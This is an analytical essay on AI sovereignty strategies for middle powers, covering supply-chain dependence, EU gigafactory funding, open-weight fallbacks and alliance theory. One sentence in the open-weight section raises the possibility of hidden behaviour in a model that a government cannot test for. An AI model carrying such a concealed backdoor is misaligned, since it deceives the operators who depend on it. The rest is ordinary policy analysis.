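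In other countries, too, membership and dependence do not always match. Saudi Arabia appears on neither list, but its company Humain relies on Nvidia and has ruled out Huawei. The Emirates belongs to Pax Silica, whose members seek to build "trusted information networks", but its telecoms operators had earlier chosen to keep Huawei's equipment. G42 gave up Chinese hardware two years before Pax Silica existed.

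Signing has not reduced the members' need for Chinese supplies either. Pax Silica aims to develop other sources of critical minerals, but a rare-earth mine begun outside China when the initiative launched would, with an average lead time, start producing around 2033.

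## The policy options and what each costs

Joining Pax Silica or WAICO does not secure chips or models, so a government still has to decide what to build, what to buy and whom to buy it from. The main proposals of 2026 are based on the view that no middle power can supply every layer of AI alone, but they differ on where to put limited money and diplomatic effort.

### What the proposals recommend

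Chatham House describes four options. A state can specialise, becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. It can align, committing fully to the American or Chinese ecosystem in return for preferential access. It can share, pooling money, rules and bargaining power with other states. Or it can hedge, assembling its AI from several foreign suppliers and building its own capacity only where independence is essential. Chatham House concludes that none guarantees full sovereignty, though each gives a state some influence.

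Brookings favours a form of sharing it calls modular sovereignty. Europe, Japan, South Korea and others would jointly fund work that needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each country kept control of its own applications. The group would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where customers may reject a Chinese operator at any price.

Woodward and Rogoyski propose a layered strategy to protect against a sudden loss of access. It combines negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computers that can run open-weight models, pooled regional capacity, training for specialists, and ordinary cybersecurity. They think a state with little money would almost certainly gain more protection today by securing its critical systems than by training a model.

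Anton Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle powers, puts imports first. He wants governments to sign several long-term deals for the best foreign models and keep a modest capability at home or with close allies. He prefers the United States to China as a supplier, and he co-wrote a report on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies.

*Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, RAND, 2026) is the most pessimistic about independence. Ahmed and Chorev expect AI to widen the gap between middle powers and great powers, although the great powers will also continue to depend on others. They advise managing dependence by building national capacity and shaping the arrangements for cooperation.

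### Aligning with one supplier

A government that aligns with a great power offers to invest there, match its security rules or remove a rival's equipment in exchange for chips, cloud services and models. It gains advanced technology quickly without paying to develop it. Chatham House thinks this can be the most rational choice for states that face acute security threats, lack technical capacity or already have a close relationship with the supplier.

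The United Arab Emirates is the leading example. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has also accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China. Chatham House attributes its favourable terms to its capital, energy and location. A country without these could expect worse terms.

Alignment fails when the supplier's priorities change. Chips, cloud services and closed models would then all be at risk, because one government can restrict all three. The aligned state would also have little to bargain with, because it would already have given up the alternative. Chatham House therefore advises governments to demand concessions when they align, to specify in writing when the supplier may suspend access, and to keep enough engineers to evaluate and replace foreign systems.

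Governments can also drift into alignment by buying products that companies market as "sovereign" clouds, data centres or models. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare these sales with twentieth-century oil concessions, in which Middle Eastern governments gave foreign companies exclusive rights over land and lost some control of their territory. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because oil companies came for a resource the host already had, while AI companies offer to bring one. Their recommendation to measure how much technology passes to the buyer is still useful. A ministry could ask whether its own staff could run the system if the supplier left.

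### Keeping both suppliers

Chatham House gives Japan as its example of hedging. Japan uses Nvidia processors and American cloud services, works with domestic companies such as SoftBank, and funds Japanese-language models. None of these suppliers is Chinese, so Japan is not hedging between the two powers in Kuik's sense. This mix of suppliers protects Japan against one company's prices or failures, but much less against a decision by the US government.

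To protect itself against either government, a country needs both an American and a Chinese supplier in the same layer, because relying on one for some layers and the other for the rest raises the risk of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, to keep an open-weight model as a fallback, and to test switching between them regularly. An untested fallback may need different software or more computing power than the organisation has.

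Using both American and Chinese models is fairly cheap, and companies such as Coinbase already do so to save money. For a whole government, the main costs are staff who can connect different systems and contracts that forbid proprietary formats. Chatham House warns that dependence on one supplier can build up unnoticed as an organisation stores data in that supplier's format, writes software for its interface and trains staff on its tools.

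Buying from both American and Chinese suppliers is hardest for chips, because Huawei cannot yet supply them in large quantities and Washington has warned that using Huawei's chips may break American law. A state that buys models from both sides may still depend entirely on American chips. Buying from both may also make both sides suspicious, especially in defence, so the option works best where neither supplier demands exclusivity.

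### Holding a chokepoint

Chatham House suggests that states making something others cannot replace could trade it for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. It advises governments to build this bargaining power by auditing their supply chains, concentrating investment in one or two areas, and blocking foreign purchases of strategic companies. It regards Google's 2014 acquisition of the London AI company DeepMind, for over $500 million, as a major strategic loss for Britain.

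Few governments can create a chokepoint deliberately. TSMC has operated since 1987, and nobody knows which companies will be as important in the 2030s. Vietnam has the more modest aim of raising its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 percent in ten years, according to Liu. Even if it succeeds, customers could turn to the suppliers of the other 92 percent.

Using a chokepoint can also destroy it. Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. Leicht nevertheless urges middle powers to use their bottlenecks aggressively in negotiations, while Brookings warns that using them to apply pressure would invite confrontation. A threat is more likely to push customers towards substitutes than the kind of exchange Chatham House proposes.

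Relying on a chokepoint can also fail as it did for the Netherlands, where ASML's monopoly attracted American demands instead of preventing them. The protection is only indirect, since a country can make the machines that print chips, as the Netherlands does, and still depend on foreign companies for processors, cloud services and models.

### Pooling with peers: the EU's gigafactories

Pooling lets states buy together what none would buy alone. The EU gets over 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure from outside, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026). Its largest attempt to pool computing power is the tender for AI gigafactories that opened on 30 July 2026. EuroHPC JU, the joint supercomputing body of the EU and participating states, runs the tender, and its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide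 the planned sites into two groups.

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 each | 40,000 each |
| Minimum at full size | 75,000 each | 100,000 each |
| Firm EU money | €100 million each | €200 million each |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million each | up to €800 million each |

The scheme works in four steps:

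1. Companies, investors and public bodies form a consortium, led by a coordinator under European control, and pay to build the site.
2. EuroHPC JU and national governments agree in advance to buy computing time there.
3. The site must open within 18 months of signing. Public payments start then and continue for five years.
4. If the EU's next long-term budget provides the money, governments buy more time and the consortium expands the site.

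The public sector is therefore a large early customer, and its promised payments should make it easier for the consortium to borrow. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution, which cannot exceed 17 percent of what a site spends on computing infrastructure. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on that infrastructure to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion.

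Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only about €1 billion of the EU's share of the funding is secure. The other €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed. The headline total of €30 billion also includes national contributions and at least €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract from private investors.

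American companies are spending far more than the gigafactory programme's total of about $35 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that five of them will invest up to $828 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. At that rate, they spend as much every 15 days as the whole programme's total. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies' figure includes ordinary data centres and sites in Europe.

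At their minimum full size, the seven European gigafactories would together have the computing power of 600,000 H100s, or roughly 158,000 GB300s. Colossus 2, a single site run by SpaceX's AI division, already has about 550,000 current-generation accelerators, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The consortia may build more than the minimum, but the EU will not pay them extra for it.

The schedule is also slipping. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria* (2026) reported on 22 October that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The lack of bids at that point proves little, since bidders often wait until the end. But EuroHPC JU then moved the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence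 Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported that the deadline for large sites had also moved again, to 30 December, to give bidders more time. In Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, a manager at České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company planning a bid, complained that another unexpected delay looked unprofessional.

National rivalry is a deeper problem. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven gigafactories to train next generation AI technologies* (2026) reports that ten countries want to host a site and that France has signalled it will bid alone. The matching-funds requirement favours richer states. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the national approach "completely stupid" and wanted a much larger European effort, according to Creative Collaboration's *EU AI gigafactory plan stumbles as delays alienate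 partners* (2026). The same article puts SoftBank's planned data-centre investment in France at up to €75 billion, more than twice the total for all seven gigafactories.

The sites would still reduce one dependence, because their core operations must stay in the EU, under European law and European staff, and consortia must plan for a European software stack within four years of opening. But large commercial customers, including American cloud companies, may run their share of a site outside these sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen their users. This exemption helps a consortium fill its machines, but it could leave some services under less European control than the site itself.

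Europe is still exposed to foreign suppliers for chips. EuroHPC JU encourages but does not require bidders to introduce European processors in the second phase, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with the American firms Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help consortia get hardware. A later export restriction would leave installed processors running but could stop the expansion.

Brookings compares two earlier European projects to explain what pooling needs. Airbus had a company with its own money, responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no single party responsible for delivering a product. The gigafactories fall between the two, because each consortium must deliver a site but nobody has to deliver a European model.

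A broader group would cost more. Brookings estimates that its plan would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national instruments can plausibly provide only tens of billions. It proposes to fill part of the gap through public purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so committing 1 percent of that would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money planned for the gigafactories over their lifetime. The commitments would have to bind governments and comply with world trade rules on public procurement, perhaps by using the security exceptions.

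### Would Washington retaliate against a group?

Brookings expects the United States to react even to a carefully designed coalition. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, pressure security partners or threaten tariffs on semiconductors. In a draft letter to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, the State Department objected to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Brookings notes that this wording could cover a project by allies that is unrelated to China.

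Brookings advises the group to join Pax Silica where interests match and build separate capacity where they do not. To prepare, the group would stockpile accelerators, buy from several suppliers, and make its software easy to move. The United States also depends on European, Japanese and Korean tools and memory, which gives Washington a reason for restraint. This argument is only partly convincing, because Brookings also advises the group not to use that dependence as pressure, and suppliers that promise never to withhold anything do little to deter anyone.

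Leicht's more aggressive approach would deter better, and China's rare-earth controls did loosen American chip policy in 2025. But allies, unlike China, rely on American troops, so they would risk retaliation in defence as well as technology. Some would probably leave the group before others.

A group can pool computing power fairly safely, but it will face more pressure from Washington if it tries to replace American products. Washington has little reason to object to the gigafactories, since European taxpayers would help to pay for American processors. Infobae reports that the Commission links its letters of intent with the three chipmakers to the recent trade agreement with the United States. A binding preference for European and Asian suppliers would invite a stronger response because it would take business from American companies.

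### Negotiating guaranteed access

A country that cannot build the best models can try to secure better terms for buying them. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies if access stops. Leicht proposes a "compute for access" bargain, in which a country hosts or finances data centres and a developer promises capacity to that country's government and companies. He thinks the US-UK technology agreement pointed in the right direction, but it has stalled.

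Leicht separates three risks, which need different protection:

1. A supplier may raise prices or offer a weaker product. Customers can protect themselves by keeping their software compatible with several models.
2. A supplier may ration computing power, for example to train its own next model. Nobody can stockpile answers from a model, so customers need contracts with providers in several countries.
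3. A supplier's government may cut access completely. A country can then rely only on secure domestic systems for its most important work, and on a weaker model from itself or a dependable ally.

Under a guarantee, the buyer spends money on data centres, often makes political concessions, and loses some flexibility by committing to buy for years. Chips, cloud services and models remain under foreign control, so the buyer's access to them depends on whether the guarantee is honoured.

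There are good reasons to doubt promises of access to American AI. Europe built Galileo, its own satellite navigation system, despite its alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI are even less credible than those about GPS, because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders, creditors and their home government. An American company also has to obey an export order, whatever its contracts say.

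Leicht replies that a complete cutoff would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for years. Foreign customers provide a growing share of American developers' revenue, which strengthens his point. But the June 2026 withdrawal showed that Washington would accept some commercial damage to deal with a security concern, though it restored access within weeks.

A guarantee is therefore more believable against the first two risks than against the third. Companies can commit to prices and capacity, and a court can award damages if they break those commitments. A treaty or published rule would be more useful against a government order than a commercial contract, though a later administration could still change it. Advance notice would help even then, because a hospital with 60 days to move to another model would lose much less than one that had to stop in an afternoon.

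### Running open-weight models on domestic hardware

A government can keep a copy of a model and run it on machines it controls instead of relying on a promise. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a system for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language or a particular field would cost single-digit millions, and a body able to test models would cost tens of millions a year.

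Kimi K3 is free to download, so most of the cost of running it is hardware and staff. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators, although 24 could just hold the model. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that rate, one installation of 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A national service would need many installations, plus spares, and would need engineers even when use was light.

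Britain, the best-documented case, has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Isambard-AI, its supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single training cluster for a frontier model draws 25 to 35 times as much. Isambard-AI is therefore too small to train frontier models, but it can run and adapt existing ones, and a group of British companies is using it to build an open-weight national model.

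Users also give up performance, since Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models in the British and American hacking tests. Much defensive work, such as sorting security alerts and reviewing code, does not need the best model, but the difference would matter much more to a country that has to find new flaws before attackers do.

The best open models are Chinese, and analysts disagree about whether they are insurance or a new dependence. Leicht argues that open models usually trail the leading models by a generation, and that Chinese developers may stop publishing theirs once other countries rely on them. Woodward and Rogoyski see them as a fallback that no government can switch off, but only if users keep their own copies and the hardware to run them. Brookings favors using open models from any country when doing so is safe and cheap, and spending the savings elsewhere.

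The disagreement is partly about how long an interruption would last, because a stored copy of a model helps in a short one but not in a long halt to new releases. Leicht's warning is therefore a reason to save each good model when it is released, rather than to refuse it. The main exception is sensitive work, where hidden behaviour in a model could matter and a government may be unable to test for it.

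Washington could also interfere with this fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If those restrictions reached allies, the United States could affect both a country's main supply and its reserve. That month the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies that wanted to keep access to these models, proposed distinguishing services that a Chinese company operates from public weights that someone else runs domestically. A rule on those lines would preserve most of the fallback.

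New processors are the most exposed part of this option, as they are for the gigafactories, and a better model may need more processors than a country's machines contain.

### Building a national frontier model

The most expensive option is to train a model that matches the leading American and Chinese ones. This would give a country control over the training data, the finished model and later versions. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, no state outside the United States and China is credibly on course to train such a model independently.

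Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, or 2.4 times a year measured from 2016. If a country could match the leading developers today for $500 million, matching them two years later would cost about $2.9 billion at the slower rate and $6.1 billion at the faster one. Growth may be slowing, and projections for late 2027 range from $1 billion to $3 billion for a frontier model. A one-gigawatt data centre would cost nearly another $40 billion.

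Matching an old model, by contrast, gets cheaper over time. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so after two years a developer needs about an eighth as much. The $500 million model would then cost about $60 million to reproduce, even if chip prices stayed the same. A determined country can therefore always build a model somewhat behind the best.

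Leicht thinks governments often waste money on such models and, worse, delay better decisions. If following the leaders costs a fixed share of what leading costs, the expense rises every year, while most revenue goes to the leaders. Governments may then protect the national developer through regulation, tax advantages or public purchasing, which leaves their own companies with worse tools. They may also keep waiting for a project whose developers always report progress, until it is too late to negotiate good import terms.

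Supporters mostly defend a different kind of model. Brookings recommends shared models for machines and infrastructure, starting from Noetra's work in Japan. Woodward and Rogoyski support adapting open models for languages and fields that the market neglects. Yew and colleagues report that GPT-4 output describing the Dokdo islands as disputed between Japan and South Korea encouraged Korean efforts to build national models. They also report that Singapore's SEA-LION outperformed leading companies' models on Indonesian languages. An import deal might not meet these needs.

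Leicht accepts a limited role for weaker models, such as European allies keeping a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback, provided that supporting it did not distort their choice of imports. His criticism therefore applies most to governments that promise a frontier model on a small budget, and least to cheap adaptations of existing models. South Korea's competition reduces one of the dangers he describes, because officials regularly eliminate teams and so must decide whether each one still deserves money.

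Chips are again the weak point. A country could train its own frontier model and still need Washington to let Nvidia sell it processors for the next one. Its model would also fall behind within months if it stopped spending, whereas a country with good import contracts would get the next version of a foreign model without paying to train it.

### The options by layer

The options differ most in what they do for chips, computing power and models.

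| Option | Main cost | Chips | Computing power | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align with one supplier | Investment and political concessions | One foreign government controls access | Mostly the supplier's companies | One foreign government controls access to closed models |
| Keep both | Staff and duplicate systems | Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia in volume | Alternatives exist, but Chinese capacity abroad is small | Two sources, if the software works with both |
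| Hold a chokepoint | Decades of concentrated investment | Bargaining power only | Bargaining power only | Bargaining power only |
| Pool with peers | At least €4–5 billion for each gigafactory | Still American | Shared, under local law | Still foreign unless members train one together |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Long contracts, data centres, concessions | Little change unless the deal covers them | Reserved capacity, if the promise holds | Better terms, but still open to government orders |
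| Run open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Installed chips work; new ones are foreign | Domestic | Current version is safe; later ones are not |
| Build a national frontier model | $1–3 billion a model by late 2027, plus data centres | Still American | Domestic, at very large scale | Independent for as long as spending keeps up |

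## Do states treat AI suppliers as they treat allies?

Alliance theorists expect a state that fears losing its protector to offer it more, unless the state has an alternative to invest in. European governments behaved roughly this way after the United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026. Germany, the Netherlands and the EU joined the American-led Pax Silica later that month, while France, where Mistral is based, promised more money for its own AI industry.

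The timing is weak evidence, however. Signing Pax Silica committed nobody to spend money or restrict trade, and governments had probably planned the June summit before the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic. G42, the Abu Dhabi technology group, is a better case because it gave up its Chinese investments and hardware to get access to American chips. It could not get enough good chips elsewhere, so it moved closer to the supplier that was restricting it.

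### Losing supply or joining a quarrel

More governments now seem to fear losing American supply than fear being drawn into American restrictions on China. Nearly all of them buy American chips or models, while few sell China anything that Washington wants to stop. *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (Chan and Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that access to advanced AI in countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". Japan has similar doubts about American military supplies. Lai-Ha Chan describes reported delays in the delivery of 400 Tomahawk missiles to Japan after the war with Iran depleted American stocks.

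The Netherlands and South Korea have more reason to fear entrapment, because their companies earn a lot in China. Snyder thought that a government could usually ease its fear of entrapment only by worsening its fear of abandonment, and vice versa. The Dutch government has so far avoided that choice by joining Pax Silica while opposing the American bill that would stop ASML from servicing machines in China. It can do both only as long as Washington does not make a servicing ban a condition of good standing.

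### What commitment brings

Chip allocations don't fit well with either Snyder's reasoning, which implies that a government loses bargaining power when it commits itself firmly, or Schweller's idea of bandwagoning for profit, which implies that early joiners collect rewards. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the same number of chips. G42 had by then given up its Chinese suppliers, whereas Humain, a new company, had little to give up and only ruled out buying from Huawei. This may have helped G42 to open the negotiations, but it did not bring a larger first allocation.

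Membership did not bring better terms either. In November 2026, Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, came under the same American chip licensing rule as Malaysia, which had signed the agreement for China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

In 2025, after China restricted rare earth exports, the United States loosened its rules on selling it Nvidia's H20 chip. This is the clearest concession in the record, and it went to the customer that could do its supplier the most damage, even though China has promised Washington no loyalty.

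### Fear of China and the use of Chinese products

Governments that see China as a military threat can be expected to be willing to pay to avoid Chinese suppliers, and other governments to avoid them only if forced to. Mobile networks mostly fit this expectation, since Japan shut out Huawei while operators in the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia kept it.

Countries' choices of open-weight models do not always follow their alliances. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly border clash in 2020, and India bans many Chinese apps, but its government arranged to host DeepSeek's R1 model on Indian servers. Takahiro Tsuchiya, a professor in Kyoto, told the Associated Press that Japan would not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications". This was his own assessment, not government policy, but it would be the opposite of how Japan treated Huawei. A network supplier keeps maintaining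 and updating its equipment, while a developer has no further contact with a model once someone else has downloaded it. Fear of China therefore seems to affect purchases mainly where the Chinese company would stay involved.

### Is the room to hedge shrinking?

Scholars disagree about how long states can avoid choosing between the United States and China. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Strategic Choices for Middle Powers Navigating U.S.-China Competition* contrasts the views of two American scholars. Jennifer Lind argues that only these two countries have the full range of great-power capabilities, which implies that other states can spread their trade but must eventually choose who protects them. Emma Ashford sees a more fragmented world and warns that American tariffs and pressure on allies could drive them towards other arrangements.

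States have less room than before to hedge between American and Chinese suppliers of AI chips, but more room to do so with models. Washington demands exclusivity on chips and can withhold them. A Malaysian deputy minister withdrew her announcement about Huawei's AI chips within a day. Models are easier to hedge on because Chinese developers publish strong ones and Washington has not yet told other governments to avoid them. In September 2026, Humain, which buys Nvidia's chips and rules out Huawei's, unveiled a platform built on an open Chinese model.

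Membership of the two AI groupings has yet to provide a proper test of the idea that governments stop hedging once a supplier demands exclusivity. Kazakhstan joined both before the State Department said publicly that it would not trust Pax Silica members that engage substantively in rival initiatives. Indonesia, which is only in WAICO, still hopes to avoid choosing. "We should be able to be part of both," said Mari Pangestu, vice chair of its National Economic Council. Chan and Tang report that Singapore says it is considering WAICO as well. If it joined despite the American statement, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

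### Do great powers go easy on states they need?

Simón and Figiaconi expect great powers to leave valuable hedgers alone, because pressure might push them to the other side. They contrast this with Timothy Crawford's view that a great power will keep seeking small, gradual changes in such a state's position. The Dutch record fits Crawford's view better. American demands began with ASML's most advanced machines, moved on to older ones, and by 2026 extended in Congress to servicing machines that China already owns.

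Part of the reason is that the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are not really hedgers. All three rely on the United States for defence, so Washington is not very worried that they will change sides. Kazakhstan could change sides more easily, and there is no public sign that Washington has punished it for joining WAICO.

In at least one dispute, China was gentler with a country that controlled a chokepoint than with one that did not. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwan" in 2021, China halted direct trade and pressed multinational companies to drop Lithuanian parts. Two years later the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's machines, which did China far more economic harm. China responded mainly by requiring export licences for two chipmaking metals, regardless of the buyer's country. The comparison is imperfect because Taiwan's status matters unusually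 much to Beijing, but China also needed ASML's machines, whereas it did not need Lithuania's goods.

### Allies, elites and the public

Lim and Cooper argued that treaty allies of the United States could hardly hedge. Governments' choices in AI partly support this argument. Japan, South Korea and Britain have stayed out of WAICO, while Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam have signed. But India and the United Arab Emirates, which have no alliance with the United States, have also stayed out.

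A survey of Southeast Asian elites suggests that an alliance by itself explains little. *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), produced for the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, asked 2,008 officials, academics, business people and others which power the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) should choose if it had to align with one. The survey ran online from 5 January to 20 February 2026.

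| Country | US treaty ally | Chose the US, 2025 | Chose the US, 2026 | AI grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Yes | 86.4% | 76.8% | Pax Silica |
| Vietnam | No | 73.5% | 59.2% | WAICO |
| Thailand | Yes | 44.4% | 45.0% | Neither, on the published lists |
| Singapore | No | 52.9% | 33.7% | Pax Silica |
| Malaysia | No | 29.2% | 32.0% | WAICO |
| Indonesia | No | 27.8% | 19.9% | WAICO |

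Respondents in Thailand, a US ally, were less inclined towards Washington than those in Vietnam, which is not an ally but has a bitter maritime dispute with China. Governments do not simply follow elite opinion. Singapore's government moved closer to Washington in AI in a year when support for the United States among Singaporean respondents fell by 19 points.

Across the region, 52.0 percent chose China and 48.0 percent the United States. The leader has changed every year since 2024, when China had 50.5 percent, according to International Intrigue's *The State of Southeast Asia*. The sample is not random, and each country counts equally, so fewer than 70 respondents from Timor-Leste carry as much weight as 246 from Singapore. Leaving out Timor-Leste, which was added to the average this year, would reduce China's share only to 51.4 percent.

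The choice reflects more than trust. More respondents trust the United States (44.0 percent) than China (39.8 percent), but Lin and colleagues suggest that economic ties incline countries towards Beijing. Only 6.3 percent thought ASEAN actually had to choose. Worry about American power is growing, however. Fulcrum, the institute's commentary site, notes that for the first time, respondents concerned about American economic and political influence outnumber those who welcome it.

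Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026) surveyed 13,696 adults in 12 mostly middle-income countries between February and May. A median of 43 percent trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 35 percent for the United States and 34 percent for the EU. The Philippines was the only country where people trusted the United States more than both China and the EU.

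Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found the reverse order a year earlier, with medians of 53 percent trusting the EU to regulate the use of AI, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Chan and Tang present the recent results as growing trust in China, but Pew surveyed a different set of 25 countries in 2025, so the figures cannot be compared to show a change.

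People's answers about AI also follow their general view of a country. In Peru, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of China trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 26 percent of those with an unfavourable view. Views of China differ sharply between high- and middle-income countries. Pew Research Center's *How do views of China differ across high- and middle-income countries?* (2026), which covers 45,658 people in 37 countries, reports that at least seven in ten people in Japan and South Korea view China unfavourably, while about three quarters or more in Indonesia and Malaysia view it favourably.

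The wider shift extends to American allies. Canada was among the 25 of 36 countries and territories where more people viewed China favourably than the United States, according to WRVO's *China and Xi favored over U.S. and Trump in many nations* (2026).

People also judge a country's skill in AI separately from whether they trust it. In a Public First poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries, most respondents thought that China was ahead in AI, but The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust. Such polls are better evidence of the political backlash a government might face over a supplier than of what governments will buy.

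### Where the comparison breaks

No AI supplier promises to defend its customers. For Snyder, abandonment usually means that an ally fails to keep a commitment, but no treaty obliges the United States to sell chips to Japan, so refusing might damage Washington's credibility less than deserting an ally in war would. But the same government licenses Japan's chips and protects its territory, so it could link the two in a negotiation.

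The suppliers are also companies with interests of their own. Soldiers leave when their government orders them home and rarely lobby against the order, while Nvidia has pushed Washington to allow wider sales and Anthropic worked to restore the access that the Commerce Department had cut off. Foreign customers therefore have advocates inside the supplying country. But companies can also fail without any government acting. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that leading AI developers have borrowed far more than they earn, so a loss of market confidence could disrupt their services or put them under new owners.

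A state can also divide its AI supply between rivals in ways that it could hardly divide its defence. Humain runs a Chinese model on American chips, but few states could ask one rival to guard the northern border and the other the southern one. No one can recall an open-weight model, so losing its developer does much less immediate harm than losing an ally's garrison.

A protector usually benefits when its ally grows stronger, but a technology supplier that strengthens its customer may be creating a competitor. Lai-Ha Chan reports that the US deputy secretary of state, Christopher Landau, warned in New Delhi in March 2026 against repeating with India what he saw as Washington's mistake of letting China build up markets and then outcompete American companies. Although India belongs to Pax Silica, it had good reason to read this as a limit on American help.

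### Why Europe paid for its own satellite navigation

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. In 1996 the United States pledged to offer its Global Positioning System (GPS) free to civilian users worldwide, but its European allies then decided to spend €3.6 billion on a system of their own. After two decades of inflation, that is roughly the price of one of the EU's planned AI gigafactories. *GPS versus Galileo*, a US Air Force study, finds that the Europeans wanted better performance, independence from the United States, and business opportunities. They had originally hoped to take part in an international system under the United Nations, but Washington would not give up control of GPS or run a second system.

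Many American officials found the fear of a GPS cutoff absurd. SpaceNews recounts that they insisted for years that a general shutdown was inconceivable. Lewis (2004), in *Galileo and GPS*, put the likelihood of a shutdown for Europe at nil and added that Americans suspected Europe of really wanting commercial advantage or some control over American military activity. Washington's conduct supported its assurances. It had always made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, but it did not degrade the signal further during the wars in Bosnia and Kosovo. It ended the degradation in 2000 and did not restore it for the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

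American assurances were about intentions, however, while many Europeans wanted a guarantee of service. ESA's *Why Europe needs Galileo* points out that the military operators of GPS and its Russian equivalent did not guarantee an uninterrupted signal. In 2000 a fault left Oklahoma, Kansas and Nebraska without GPS for 18 minutes. European transport rules called for a provider that would accept legal liability for failures.

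Europe went ahead with Galileo despite American pressure. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, warned EU defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals could interfere with military GPS and harm future NATO operations. Germany, the main holdout, agreed to the project less than three months later, citing its "considerable political, strategic and economic importance" (Los Angeles Times, 2002). The two sides eventually compromised, with Europe protecting the American military signal and both agreeing to use a common design for civilian signals.

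Europe began to benefit from Galileo before launching any of its satellites. Washington had promised to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal by 2006 but stopped in 2000, and Lewis attributes the early decision partly to the threat of Galileo. One would expect such a concession under Clayton and colleagues' model of economic coercion.

Europeans have a stronger reason to doubt assurances about AI than they had about GPS, because Washington has cut off a service that allies were using. But their threat to build an alternative is weaker. Galileo was affordable and its satellites last for years, whereas a rival to the best AI models needs constant new spending. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led AI project that allies would help to fund and supply. If Washington excluded them, they could start a joint project without it, which the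 paper calls very much a second-best alternative that might still give them leverage. That leverage depends on Washington believing that they would pay for the project.

### Is it hedging at all?

Galileo gave Europe an alternative to one friendly supplier, so it was closer to insurance than to hedging between rivals. Lai-Ha Chan thinks much of what middle powers do today is similar. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together against pressure from stronger countries, by which he meant the United States as well as China. The leaders of Japan and South Korea have met four times in six months, and their governments are cooperating more closely on supply chains and energy without playing one great power off against the other.

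Simón and Figiaconi object to the word "hedging" for another reason. They limit it to security, because a state that clearly balances against China may still trade heavily with it. Japan does, and has resisted American calls to cut economic ties. On this view, a Japanese company's use of a Chinese model is no evidence of which side Japan would take in a crisis.

A purchase becomes hedging when a government gives something up to keep both rivals available. Kazakhstan's double membership meets that standard. India gave up little by hosting R1, so hosting it was ordinary diversification. Humain's use of a Chinese model is also diversification for now, but it would become hedging if Washington objected and Saudi Arabia kept the model anyway.

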